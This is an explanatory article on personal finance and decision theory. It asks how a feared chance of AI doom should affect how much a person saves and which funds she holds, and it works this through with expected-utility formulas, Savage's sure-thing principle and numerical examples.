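# Saving and investing as if the world survives: when a risk of AI doom should change financial choices

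## Two opposite conclusions from the same fear

Personal finance and decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, both bear on whether the risk of an AI catastrophe should change how people save and invest. Saving for retirement means spending less now so as to have money to spend in thirty or forty years. Some people who build or study AI see a serious chance that, well before then, it will kill everyone or permanently take control of the world. If that happens, a pension started today will never pay out.

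The question has recently spread beyond specialists. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Less than two weeks later, an Irish Times opinion column, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), asked in its headline whether there was any point in paying into a pension.

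"Doom" here means an outcome after which a person's money buys nothing, such as human extinction or a complete AI takeover. A surviving world is any future in which doom has not happened by the date the person needs the money.

Suppose a 35-year-old saver thinks there is a 20% chance of AI doom within the next ten years. She takes home $60,000 a year and has been putting $6,000 of it into a retirement account, invested in a fund that tracks the whole stock market. Two friends who share her fear and also put the chance at 20% give her opposite advice.

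One friend tells her to spend the money now. Saving means going without today, and there is a one in five chance that she will never get to use what she saves. A holiday this summer carries almost no such risk. So she should save less, perhaps nothing.

The other friend tells her to ignore doom when she thinks about money. If doom comes, a careful saver will end up no better off than a spendthrift. Her financial plans can only make a difference if the world survives, so she should plan as if the 20% were zero.

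Both friends have counterparts in real life. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported on the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on making advanced AI behave as its makers intend. Soares has paid nothing into his 401(k), the standard American workplace retirement account, for about ten years, and he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left. His case is milder than the headline suggests, because he still has the account he opened at Google, and stopping contributions is much less drastic than spending everything.

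The opposite view appeared a few weeks later on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long argued about AI risk. Annapurna (2026), in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, asked whether readers had quit saving, cut their hours or started on their bucket lists before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives. A commenter called Ustice was instead being more careful with money. Even someone who is 80% confident of being dead in two years, Ustice wrote, "still need[s] a plan for the other 20%", because in that case a whole life lies ahead. If things go badly, the savings won't matter much anyway.

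Ustice's imagined pessimist is gloomier than Soares but still saves. The two camps are therefore divided by what they think follows from the fear, not by its size.

### How much to save, and what to hold

Part of the trouble is that "what should I do with my money?" covers two decisions. The saver has to choose how much to save, which means trading spending today for spending later. She also has to choose what to hold, such as stocks, bonds, cash, a house, or shares in AI chipmakers. This second choice only affects which futures her savings will pay off in.

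Deciding how much to borrow is part of deciding how much to save, because a loan that she spends today and repays in fifteen years is saving in reverse. A person who fully followed the advice to spend now would take out as many such loans as the bank allowed.

The spend-now advice is about how much to save. It gives her little help with which investments to hold, since anyone who follows it all the way has nothing left to invest. The advice to ignore doom applies most naturally to what to hold, because if everyone is dead in 2034, it makes no difference whether the account contained stocks or bonds. Ustice applies the same reasoning to how much to save, and most of the dispute is about whether that is sound.

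### The worlds she might retire into

Surviving worlds differ greatly, and a plan that suits one can be a poor fit for another.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It could lead to doom, riches, or something harder to classify, so the term doesn't imply a particular outcome.

*Ordinary continuity* is a surviving world where AI matters about as much as earlier technologies did, and jobs, prices and pensions still work. The 35-year-old grows old in roughly the way her parents did. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, expects AI to bring serious changes soon but still saves for retirement with this kind of world in mind, as he explains in *Personal AI Planning*.

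*Explosive growth* is a surviving world where output grows about ten times faster than it does today. A common threshold is 30% a year. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in under three and is almost fourteen times its starting size after a decade. Elon Musk has this sort of future in mind when he says that saving for retirement "will be irrelevant", a remark quoted in Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*. He too tells people not to save, but his reason is abundance, not doom.

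*Displacement* is a fall in a household's own income because AI replaces its labour, while the economy as a whole grows. Even explosive growth therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular saver will do well. StanislavKrym, another commenter under Annapurna's question, raised a version of this concern, suggesting that someone who expects AI to create a permanent underclass has a reason to stay out of it, and that running down their savings would make that harder.

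### What a dollar is worth in each world

Economists handle a choice like hers by listing *states of the world*. A state is a description of how things might turn out, full enough to fix what each of her options would lead to, and exactly one of the states on the list will come true. She gives each state a probability. *Utility* is a number for how well off she is in a state, given what she can spend there. The *expected utility* of a plan is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

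EU = p₁·u(c₁) + p₂·u(c₂) + …

where p is the probability of a state, c is her spending in it, and u(c) is the utility of that spending. The rule is to pick the plan with the highest total. The probabilities are her own degrees of belief, so she can apply the rule to an event that has never happened before.

An extra thousand dollars matters much more to someone living on $20,000 a year than to someone living on $200,000. *Marginal utility* is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar of spending, and it falls as spending rises. A person's *risk aversion*, written γ (gamma), measures how fast it falls. In the usual formula, marginal utility at spending c is c to the power −γ. With γ = 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to rich and poor. With γ = 1, called logarithmic utility because u(c) = ln c, doubling spending halves the value of the next dollar. With γ = 2, doubling spending cuts that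 value to a quarter.

Suppose she can buy one of two funds at the same price. Fund A pays out if she is poor in old age, and fund B pays out if she is comfortable.

| State | Probability | Spending without the fund | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 40% | $20,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Comfortable | 40% | $80,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Doom | 20% | money buys nothing | $0 | $0 |

B has an expected payout of $1,200, three times A's $400. But with γ = 1, A adds more expected utility. It adds 0.4 × ln(21,000/20,000), or about 0.0195, while B adds 0.4 × ln(83,000/80,000), or about 0.0147. B would have to pay $4,000 to match A, or about $18,800 if γ were 2. A saver with γ = 0.5 would prefer B as it stands. So a fund that pays the most on average can still be the wrong one to own, and the choice depends heavily on how poor the saver expects to be in each state and how much she minds being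 poor.

Doom adds nothing to either total. If she raised its probability to 60% and cut the other two states to 20% each, both totals would halve and A would still be ahead. Cases like this make the advice to ignore doom appealing.

The table leaves out the price of the funds. She pays for either one by giving up spending this year that she would enjoy whether or not doom comes later. To decide whether to buy a fund at all, she has to compare that certain sacrifice with a benefit that shrank when doom became more likely. The friend who tells her to spend now starts from this comparison.

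### How far apart the estimates are

Her 20% is one guess among many. People in the field call this probability p(doom), and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists a range of estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put it at 99.99%. Musk has said around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, says 10% to 20% but adds that anyone who gives such a figure is guessing based on gut feeling.

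AI researchers as a group give lower risk estimates than the best-known figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, while the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of about 50% before the speakers began, but people who choose to attend such an event are not a representative sample.

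Few of these figures are the one a saver needs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no date, and that "doom" can mean extinction to one and a permanent loss of human control to another. The definition matters because a person might still own a house and buy groceries in a world that humans no longer run, and for her savings that would not count as doom. The date matters too, and even a clear one can change when the estimate is repeated. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes him accurately but a few lines later gives the same estimate a deadline of 2030. That makes the horizon four years instead of ten, a large difference for someone planning year by year.

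The most precisely defined forecasts are also among the lowest. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, the median expert puts this chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%. Most catastrophes that meet this definition would leave survivors, so the panel's estimate for extinction should be lower still. The 35-year-old is much more worried than these experts but more optimistic than Soares.

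Opinions on timing are nearly as scattered. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the same panel forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that beats a top-tenth professional at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, for at most five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it does arrive, that expert sees a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The saver will be 48, 59 and 74 in those years. AGI could come early in her career or after she has retired.

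Those dates may well be too late. The panel also forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was a task that would take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours. FutureSearch, which tracks well-known forecasters' AGI predictions, found that every forecaster who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. During 2025, most changes were to later dates. A saver who rebuilt her pension after each of these shifts would have done it twice in little more than a year.

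The panel was split on the size of the change, as opposed to its date. On average, its experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity, a 24% chance that it will matter as much as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will matter as much as the rise of humans. The remaining 30% went to something smaller. By these estimates, a future in which things continue roughly as normal is still the most likely one in 2040, but not by enough for her to plan only for that.

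Shendruk objects that p(doom) figures have no data behind them, and Hinton more or less agrees. The saver can't wait for better figures, because she has to decide what to do with next month's pay. How much the objection should trouble her depends on which friend is right. If she can ignore doom when deciding both how much to save and what to hold, she doesn't need the 20% at all. But if she can ignore it only when choosing what to hold, how much she saves will depend on a number that nobody knows how to check.

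## The argument for ignoring doom, and its three premises

The friend who tells the saver to ignore doom is using a rule that the American statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. In his example, reprinted in *The sure-thing principle* (Savage, 1988), a businessman is thinking of buying a property, and the next presidential election will affect how good a purchase it is. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy now, without knowing who will win.

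The businessman has a reason to buy in both cases, but Savage's formal version of the rule also covers people who have a reason in only one. Suppose a person would definitely prefer option f to option g if she knew that some event would happen, and would not prefer g if she knew that it wouldn't. Then she should prefer f now, unless she thinks the event virtually impossible. For the saver, the event is the world's survival. If she would pick one fund knowing that the world survives, and doesn't care which she owns if it doesn't, she should pick that fund today.

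### What cancels, and why

The expected-utility formula leads to the same place, and it makes the assumptions easier to see. Write p_f for the chance of doom if she chooses option f. If the world survives, her utility is S_f, an average over the surviving worlds in which each counts according to how likely it is given survival. If doom comes, her life has two parts. She gets b_f from the years before doom, and d_f from whatever her money does for her afterwards. Then

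EU(f) = p_f·(b_f + d_f) + (1 − p_f)·S_f

and the same goes for option g. The argument for ignoring doom has three premises:

- The choice brings no benefit before doom, so b_f = b_g.
- Money buys nothing in doom, so d_f = d_g.
- The choice does not alter the odds of doom, so p_f = p_g, and both can be called p.

With all three in place, subtracting one total from the other removes everything about doom except its probability:

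EU(f) − EU(g) = (1 − p)·(S_f − S_g)

Unless doom is certain, 1 − p is positive, so f beats g exactly when f does better on average in the surviving worlds. The size of p affects how much the choice matters but not which option is better.

The severity of doom also doesn't affect which fund she should choose, because even extinction is equally bad whichever one she owns. Strictly, the argument requires only that both options leave her equally well off in doom. Worthless money is the simplest way for that to happen, but it isn't necessary.

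One premise is that the choice doesn't change what a person can enjoy before doom. This is usually false of decisions about how much to save, because money she doesn't save can pay for a holiday this summer. It is also false if she takes cash today for a house that she will hand over later only if the world survives. The premise is more likely to hold when she chooses between two funds, as long as neither pays an income that she spends along the way.

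The premise about the odds is easy to overlook, but without it the businessman's reasoning can justify almost anything. A driver could use it to avoid fixing his brakes. If he is going to die in a crash this year, the repair won't save him, and if he isn't, he doesn't need it, so he may as well keep the money. He wrongly treats the crash as settled, when the repair would make it less likely.

The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze gives a subtler example in *Espérance morale avec risque moral* (1987). An Olympic archer doesn't mind whether a $100 prize depends on his winning, his losing or a coin toss. He may not feel the same about $100,000, because a prize that large for losing might tempt him to miss on purpose. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Drèze's test for it is to tell the archer that a coin toss will decide whether the $100,000 goes with winning or losing, and to ask whether he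 minds if the toss comes before or after the contest. If he insists that it come before, he is probably planning to try to win or lose depending on the result. An ordinary saver has no comparable influence, because AI companies will behave the same whichever fund holds her money, but someone rich enough to influence them might be in the archer's position.

### Two funds held until 2045

Suppose the 35-year-old has $50,000 in a former employer's retirement plan and has decided not to touch it until 2045, when she will be 54. For this money, a world where doom comes in 2050 counts as a surviving world.

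She can choose between two funds. The steady fund will be worth $100,000 in 2045 in any surviving world. The growth fund will be worth $60,000 under ordinary continuity and $300,000 under explosive growth. Apart from this account, she expects to have $200,000 under ordinary continuity and $1 million under explosive growth. She thinks that if the world survives, there is a 70% chance of ordinary continuity and a 30% chance of explosive growth. Her utility is logarithmic.

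In surviving worlds, the growth fund pays $132,000 on average and the steady fund pays $100,000. But the steady fund pays more in the cases where she is poorer, and it provides about 0.05 more units of utility overall. Multiplying by the chance of survival gives the first two rows below.

| Chance of doom | Ordinary continuity | Explosive growth | Better fund | Lead in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
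| 5% | 66.5% | 28.5% | Steady | 0.048 |
| 95% | 3.5% | 1.5% | Steady | 0.0025 |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | Growth | 0.021 |

The steady fund is the better choice whether the chance of doom is 5% or 95%. Its expected advantage is nineteen times smaller at 95%, so a saver that pessimistic shouldn't spend many evenings comparing funds, since she would be giving up time before doom. But if she does choose, she should pick the same fund as the optimist.

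The growth fund is better in the last row, even though the 50% doom risk there is between the doom risks in the other two rows. In the first two rows, doom risk lowers the probabilities of both surviving worlds by the same proportion, so if the world survives, ordinary continuity is still 70% likely. This is what it means for doom risk to be unrelated to the funds' returns. In the last row, she started with no doom risk and a 70–30 split, then saw AI advance much faster than she had expected. All of the new doom risk came out of the probability of ordinary continuity. If the world survives, explosive growth is now 60% likely, and with these payouts the growth fund is better whenever that probability is above about 46%.

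Doom itself still has no effect on the ranking in that row. But whatever made her more afraid of doom also changed her view of the worlds that survive, and she has to take that into account. It is a mistake to "ignore doom" by going back to the retirement plan she had before she heard of AI risk, and Savage's rule doesn't support doing so.

### Does a shared outcome really cancel?

Some decision theorists reject the rule that lets us leave doom out of the comparison. Savage regarded his sure-thing principle as loose and turned it into stricter postulates. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) analyses the two most important. Under *separability*, if two options have the same result in some event, replacing that shared result with a different one can't change which option is better. Under *state-independence*, someone who prefers one prize to another must still prefer it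 in any single event that matters to her choices. The argument for ignoring doom depends on separability, which, according to Baccelli and Hartmann, is widely seen as the more contentious of the two.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to separability in 1953. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people would take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. If separability holds, removing it shouldn't change anyone's preference.

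A saver with these tastes might hold the steady fund when doom is 5% likely and switch to the growth fund at 95%, because she is then unlikely to get any money at all and may as well try for a large sum. Her position would be awkward, because she would want the steady fund if she knew that the world would survive, and wouldn't care if she knew that it wouldn't, but would choose the growth fund while she didn't know. If the danger passed in 2040, she would want to switch back. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, for anyone who can rank all her options consistently, separability is equivalent to a rule of case-by-case reasoning like the businessman's, so she can't give up one and keep the other. For a retirement account, which she will use only if the world survives, that is a good reason to keep both.

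### A trade that never clears

A Wall Street story comes closer than any pension to meeting all three premises. Ritholtz's *Cashin on the Cuban Missile Crisis / North Korea* reproduces Art Cashin's account of it. Cashin was new to Wall Street in October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. One day a rumour spread that Soviet rockets were in the air, and shares fell sharply near the end of trading. Cashin tried to sell, failed, and ran to a bar near the stock exchange to tell Jack, a 62-year-old trader in silver stocks.

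Jack explained to him that if you hear the missiles are flying, you buy, because if you're wrong, "the trade will never clear. We'll all be dead."

A trade clears when the buyer pays and receives the shares, some time after the two sides agree on a price. Jack's buyer therefore gives up nothing before the missiles land. If they land, he never has to pay, and money would be no use to him anyway. His order doesn't affect whether the missiles fly. If the rumour is false, he owns shares he bought during a panic.

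Jack's rule leaves nuclear war out of the decision, but shares were still a bargain that afternoon only if fear had pushed their price below what they would be worth in a world that survived. Jack also assumed that the only possible outcomes were peace and everyone being dead. After a limited nuclear war, the trade might well have cleared and left the buyer with shares in a ruined economy. Ritholtz has heard Cashin tell the story in several versions, so it is better as an illustration than as a record of how anyone traded.

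Unlike Jack's buyer, who pays after the danger has passed, a saver pays beforehand, because a pension contribution comes out of this month's pay.

### Card games, optimism and quantum survival

People who advise ignoring doom often borrow a phrase from card games, "playing to your outs". An out is a card that would rescue a player who is otherwise going to lose. She plays as if the next card will be an out, because if it isn't, she loses however she plays.

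This is close to the saver's reasoning, but the rules of a card game make it look more general than it is. Only the final result counts in the game, not enjoyment along the way, so the premise about benefits before doom holds automatically. It doesn't hold in life, where someone might enjoy a holiday before doom. The phrase can also encourage people to plan for one lucky card, whereas a saver has to weigh all the surviving worlds, including the ordinary ones, by how likely they are.

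In debates about AI, "play to your outs" has a second meaning. Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued that humanity is very likely doomed and should try to "die with dignity". Ladish found that framing demotivating and wanted a better mindset for raising humanity's odds of survival. He was writing about actions meant to change those odds, whereas the argument for ignoring doom only works for choices that don't affect them.

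A saver can also plan for survival while believing that doom is 95% likely. She can ignore that estimate when she picks the steady fund, but she needs it when she decides how much to save, or whether to take a job that might make AI safer. If she convinced herself that the risk was zero, she would still pick the right fund but could get those other decisions badly wrong. Her friend's advice to plan "as if the 20% were zero" is a safe shortcut only where all three premises hold.

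A stranger argument for ignoring doom comes from physics. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Some people conclude that a person can only experience the branches in which she survives, so she needs to plan only for those.

The quantum argument is much weaker than Savage's. His rule applies to ordinary uncertainty in a single world, while the quantum argument depends on a disputed interpretation of physics and a disputed view of what people should expect when most versions of them die. It also relies on reading the 20% as the share of branches that end in doom, but much of that 20% is uncertainty about facts such as how hard it is to control a very capable AI. If control is too hard, doom may come in nearly all the branches.

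Even if a saver accepts the physics, the quantum argument gives her no reason to ignore doom when deciding how much to save. She will live through the years before doom in the doomed branches too, so whether she takes a holiday this summer matters there as well. The argument also doesn't cover an AI takeover that leaves her alive with worthless money, because she would experience that. And anyone who took it seriously would have no selfish reason to refuse to play Russian roulette for a large prize. Savage's rule doesn't have this consequence, because pulling the trigger changes the player's odds of dying.

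### Why bets can't reveal a belief in doom

The probability of doom doesn't affect which fund she picks, so nobody can infer it from her pick. This is an example of a wider problem in economics. Savage and others hoped to measure what people believe by watching how they bet. If someone prefers a bet that pays $100 if it rains to one that pays $100 if it's sunny, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. But that inference is only safe if $100 is worth as much to her in the rain as in the sun. When the value of money to her depends on which state of the world occurs, economists say she has *state-dependent utility*.

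Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a foreigner who wants to predict an election and watches how a local expert bets. The expert believes one candidate will win, but she also thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no winnings could matter to her afterwards. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and the foreigner concludes that he will lose.

The mathematician Robert Aumann raised another case with Savage in correspondence that includes *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). A man's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In one of Baccelli's versions, the husband thinks the odds are even, but if she dies nothing will ever matter to him again. Because he doesn't care what he would win in that event, he bets exactly as he would if he thought her death impossible. Someone who applied Savage's method to his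 bets would wrongly conclude that he did think it impossible.

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, show that if a person finds every prize equally good in some state, her choices are consistent with any probability for that state from zero up to, but not including, one. The relative odds of the other states can still be found if she also answers hypothetical questions, such as whether she would rather watch football in a stadium in the rain or at home while the sun is shining. An observer who knew all of the saver's preferences might therefore learn that she thinks ordinary continuity more than twice as likely as explosive growth, but still not know whether she puts doom at 5% or 95%.

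The problem remains even if money keeps some of its value. In another version of Baccelli's example, the husband would carry on after his wife's death but enjoy everything half as much. He also thinks she is as likely to live as to die, but he bets like a man who values money equally in both cases and thinks she is twice as likely to live. As Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, probability and utility affect such choices only through their product, so the choices alone can't show whether someone thinks an outcome is less likely or values money less if it happens.

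Drèze thought that an observer could separate the two only by watching people who can influence the event. Drèze and Rustichini write in their survey of the field, *State-dependent utility and decision theory* (2000), that choices don't identify probabilities when the chooser can't influence what happens. Baccelli disputes Drèze's claim that influence is necessary, because some models of choice that depart from expected utility can also identify beliefs. But his solution helps little with states where money makes no difference, and he accepts that the problem remains for anyone who follows expected utility.

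This matters when sceptics challenge people who fear AI to back their beliefs with money. A bet that pays out only after doom is worthless to the winner, so someone who is 95% sure of doom should turn it down at any odds. Neither refusing such a bet nor owning an ordinary index fund is a sign of bad faith. Choices that bring a benefit before doom, such as saving less or borrowing money that must be repaid only if the world survives, are more informative. Soares's ten years without a contribution to his 401(k) are therefore better evidence of what he believes than anything he could do with the money already in the account.

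## Spending before the end: why doom still affects how much to save

When the saver decides how much to save, the premise about benefits before doom usually fails. If the other two premises hold, comparing plan f with plan g gives

EU(f) − EU(g) = p·(b_f − b_g) + (1 − p)·(S_f − S_g)

As before, b is what she enjoys before doom if doom comes, and S is her utility if the world survives. When she compares two funds that she can't touch until 2045, the first term is zero for both. But saving less gives her a larger b, which counts for more as p rises. The argument for ignoring doom therefore applies to which investments she should hold, but not to how much she should save.

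### A million dollars and a day to spend it

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that interest rates would be high if markets expected advanced AI soon. They count the chance of death as part of *time discounting*, the tendency to value later benefits less than earlier ones. On their view, someone who is nearly certain of extinction has no reason to save.

In one objection to their argument, two hypothetical people, Alice and Bob, agree that there is a 50% chance the Earth will explode tomorrow. Bob offers Alice $1 million today in exchange for her $1.5 million holiday home, which she will give him the day after tomorrow if they are still alive.

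Alice could reason that she gets $1 million for certain and has only a 50% chance of losing a $1.5 million house, so she comes out $250,000 ahead on average. Or she could reason that if the Earth explodes, she will be dead whether or not she has the million, and if it doesn't, she will be $500,000 worse off, which makes an average loss of $250,000.

The two answers differ by $500,000, which is the 50% chance of doom multiplied by the $1 million she would have in the bank when doom came. Money left in the bank then does nothing for her, so if she plans to keep the million, she should turn Bob down. The trade is good only if she spends the money by tomorrow and gets enough out of it. Suppose she spends the whole million on a party. She enjoys the party whether or not doom comes, and the house costs her $750,000 on average, so the party must be worth at least as much to her as $750,000 of her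 usual spending.

Hardly anyone could get that much out of one evening. But with ten years' notice, Alice could work less and travel more, and Bob's offer might be worth taking. How much more a saver should spend early depends on how long she has to spend the money and how quickly extra spending loses its value.

### How to divide the money

Suppose doom has probability p and, if it comes, will come on a known date. Suppose also that savings earn a zero real return, meaning they only keep up with inflation. Let c₁ be yearly spending before the date and c₂ yearly spending after it.

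Moving a dollar from after the date to before it adds c₁^(−γ) of utility, and the saver gets this whatever happens. The move costs her c₂^(−γ), but only if the world survives, so the expected cost is (1 − p)·c₂^(−γ). If the gain is bigger than the cost, she should move another dollar. She has found the best plan when they are equal:

c₁^(−γ) = (1 − p)·c₂^(−γ)

Rearranging gives the ratio of spending before the date to spending after it:

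c₁/c₂ = (1/(1 − p))^(1/γ)

With logarithmic utility and a 50% chance of doom, she should spend twice as much a year before the date as after it. With γ = 2, she should spend about 1.4 times as much.

Suppose someone has $5 million in savings and future income, and plans to spend $100,000 a year for 50 years. She then learns that there is a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. With logarithmic utility, her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that. This changes her spending a good deal, but it is worth only as much to her as spending 3% more every year under the old plan. If she overreacts and spends $550,000 a year for five years, leaving $50,000 a year for the rest, she does much worse than if she had ignored the risk. The loss is equivalent to cutting her spending under the old plan by 23% every year.

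| Chance of doom after year 5 | Share spent in first five years, γ = 1 | Share spent in first five years, γ = 2 | Gain over ignoring doom, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | none |
| 20% | 12% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 18% | 14% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 26% | 77% |
| 99% | 92% | 53% | 527% |

At a 20% chance of doom, she can ignore it when saving and lose almost nothing. At 90%, switching from ignoring doom to the best plan is worth as much to her as spending 77% more every year if her utility is logarithmic, or 28% more if γ = 2. Ignoring doom when saving is therefore a reasonable approximation for people who think doom is unlikely or about as likely as not, but a poor one for people who are nearly sure of it.

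### Why a small change in spending can end a person's saving

The 35-year-old can't spend wages today that won't arrive for decades, although the example above counts such wages as available. She takes home $60,000, saves $6,000 and spends $54,000. Suppose that with no risk of doom, saving this much would be exactly right, because together with her other pensions it would let her spend $54,000 a year until she is 90. Now add a 20% chance that the world ends in ten years, and assume again that savings earn a zero real return.

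With γ = 1, she should spend 25% more a year before the danger date than after it. Even if she stopped contributing altogether, the difference would be only 14%: she would spend $60,000 a year for ten years and, if the world survived, about $52,700 a year from then on. So she should stop contributing, and she would also borrow if the interest rate on a loan were no higher than inflation.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Best yearly contribution with a 20% chance of doom | Chance of doom at which she should stop contributing |
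|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 12% |
| 2 | $900 | 23% |
| 4 | $3,500 | 41% |
| 8 | $4,800 | 65% |

Her contributions change so much because they are only a tenth of her income. If she raises her spending by about a tenth, she has nothing left to contribute.

The effect on her wellbeing is much smaller. With γ = 1, stopping for ten years is worth as much to her as an extra $180 a year, so she loses only that much if she follows the advice to ignore doom. If the true risk was zero and she stopped anyway, she would lose the equivalent of about $70 a year, as long as she then saved about $7,300 a year from 45 to 65. Investments that beat inflation would make the missed contributions more costly. Still, she can be quite wrong about how much to contribute without much harm, as long as she starts again.

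It isn't obvious which row of the table describes her. Milevsky and Huang (2011), in *Spending Retirement on Planet Vulcan*, translate γ into a choice of how much to invest in shares. With typical figures for the risk and return of shares, an investor with γ = 4 would put about 40% of her money in them, and one with γ = 8 about 20%. An investor with γ = 1 would borrow to put in 150%. The 35-year-old has her whole account in the stock market, which on the same figures suggests a γ of about 1.5. That is probably too low, because most of her wealth is her future salary, which may be steadier than shares. Still, anyone who takes large investment risks but wants to save almost as usual despite a large doom risk needs a reason for combining the two.

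Someone with her finances and a 50% chance of doom in ten years should stop contributing if γ is about 5 or lower. Soares thinks the chance is higher, so his decade without contributions doesn't require an unusual taste for risk.

*How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes a simpler rule. A saver estimates the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before she retires, and saves that percentage of her normal amount. If she applies the rule to doom instead, a 20% risk means saving 80% of $6,000, or $4,800. The formula gives the same answer only if γ is about 8, and at lower values she should save less. For someone living off a large sum, the rule can instead save too little. The person with $5 million would normally keep $4.5 million for the years after the danger date. With a 50% chance of doom and logarithmic utility, she should keep about $4.1 million, but the rule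 would have her keep only $2.25 million.

The rule also treats all transformative AI as if it made savings useless, which is far too broad. Its author accepts that some of these futures would leave people in need of money and makes an exception for anyone who expects AI to take their job soon.

### A danger without a date

Nobody knows when doom would come. A *hazard rate*, written h, is the chance per year that doom happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the danger is the same each year, the saver's 20% chance of doom over ten years is a hazard of about 2.2% a year, and a 50% chance is about 6.9% a year.

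Economists already had an equation for this, because everyone faces a hazard of dying. Leung (2000), in *Why Do Some Households Save So Little?*, uses it to study why at least a fifth of elderly Americans have little or no money they could readily spend. When utility has the form used here, it becomes

planned growth of spending = (r − ρ − h)/γ

where r is the real interest rate and ρ is ordinary impatience, meaning a preference for having things sooner that has nothing to do with the risk of death. Interest makes waiting more attractive, while impatience and danger make it less so. A hazard of h lowers the planned growth of spending by h/γ a year from whatever it would otherwise have been.

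If the saver would otherwise have spent the same amount every year, a hazard of 2.2% a year means that with γ = 1 she plans to spend 20% less in ten years than now. With γ = 2, she plans to spend 11% less. This decline is gradual, whereas a known danger date produces a sudden drop. She doesn't need to change the plan as she survives each year, as long as her estimate of the hazard stays the same.

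A retiree's yearly risk of dying starts low and rises steeply. In Milevsky and Huang's main example, a 65-year-old has a 37% chance of reaching 90 and a 5% chance of reaching 100. With γ = 4, no pension and a real interest rate of 2.5%, she should plan to spend $4.61 a year at 65, $3.59 at 90 and $2.18 at 100 for every $100 she has saved at 65. Her planned spending at 90 is only 22% lower than at 65, despite a 63% chance that she will be dead by then. Retirees who mind poverty in old age this much should plan mostly for a long life, even though they probably won't live that long.

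*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that a purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish her own yearly risk of death from the yearly risk of extinction, so the two add up. For someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself, her own death is a weaker reason to spend now, because her children can spend what she saved, whereas extinction would kill them too. In the version of the model where each generation exactly replaces the last, only the extinction risk makes her discount the future. A parent who saves partly for her children should therefore reduce her saving more in response to a risk of doom than to an illness with the same odds of killing her.

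If the hazard stays constant, someone who keeps preparing for doom and surviving can end up much poorer. Suppose the person with $5 million thinks there is a 50% chance of doom in five years, survives, and makes the same forecast again every five years. In each five-year period, she spends twice as much a year as she plans to spend afterwards. She spends about $182,000 a year in the first period, then $164,000, $145,000 and $127,000 in the next three. If the danger passes after twenty years, she has about $64,000 a year for the remaining thirty. She wasn't foolish, because she got to spend more in four periods that she thought might be her last. But she now has far less than someone who ignored doom and still has $100,000 a year.

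### When she should spend everything

Even at a 99% chance of doom, the person with $5 million and logarithmic utility keeps about 8% of the money, enough for some $9,000 a year after the danger date. When γ is 1 or higher, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as spending approaches zero, so someone with nothing else to live on should keep some savings unless she is certain of doom.

Most people do have other income, such as wages or a state pension. Suppose the same person will receive $20,000 a year after the danger date whatever she does with her $5 million. Spending the whole sum in five years would give her $1 million a year, fifty times what she will live on afterwards. By the ratio formula, spending it all is right if the chance of doom is at least 98% with γ = 1, or at least 99.96% with γ = 2.

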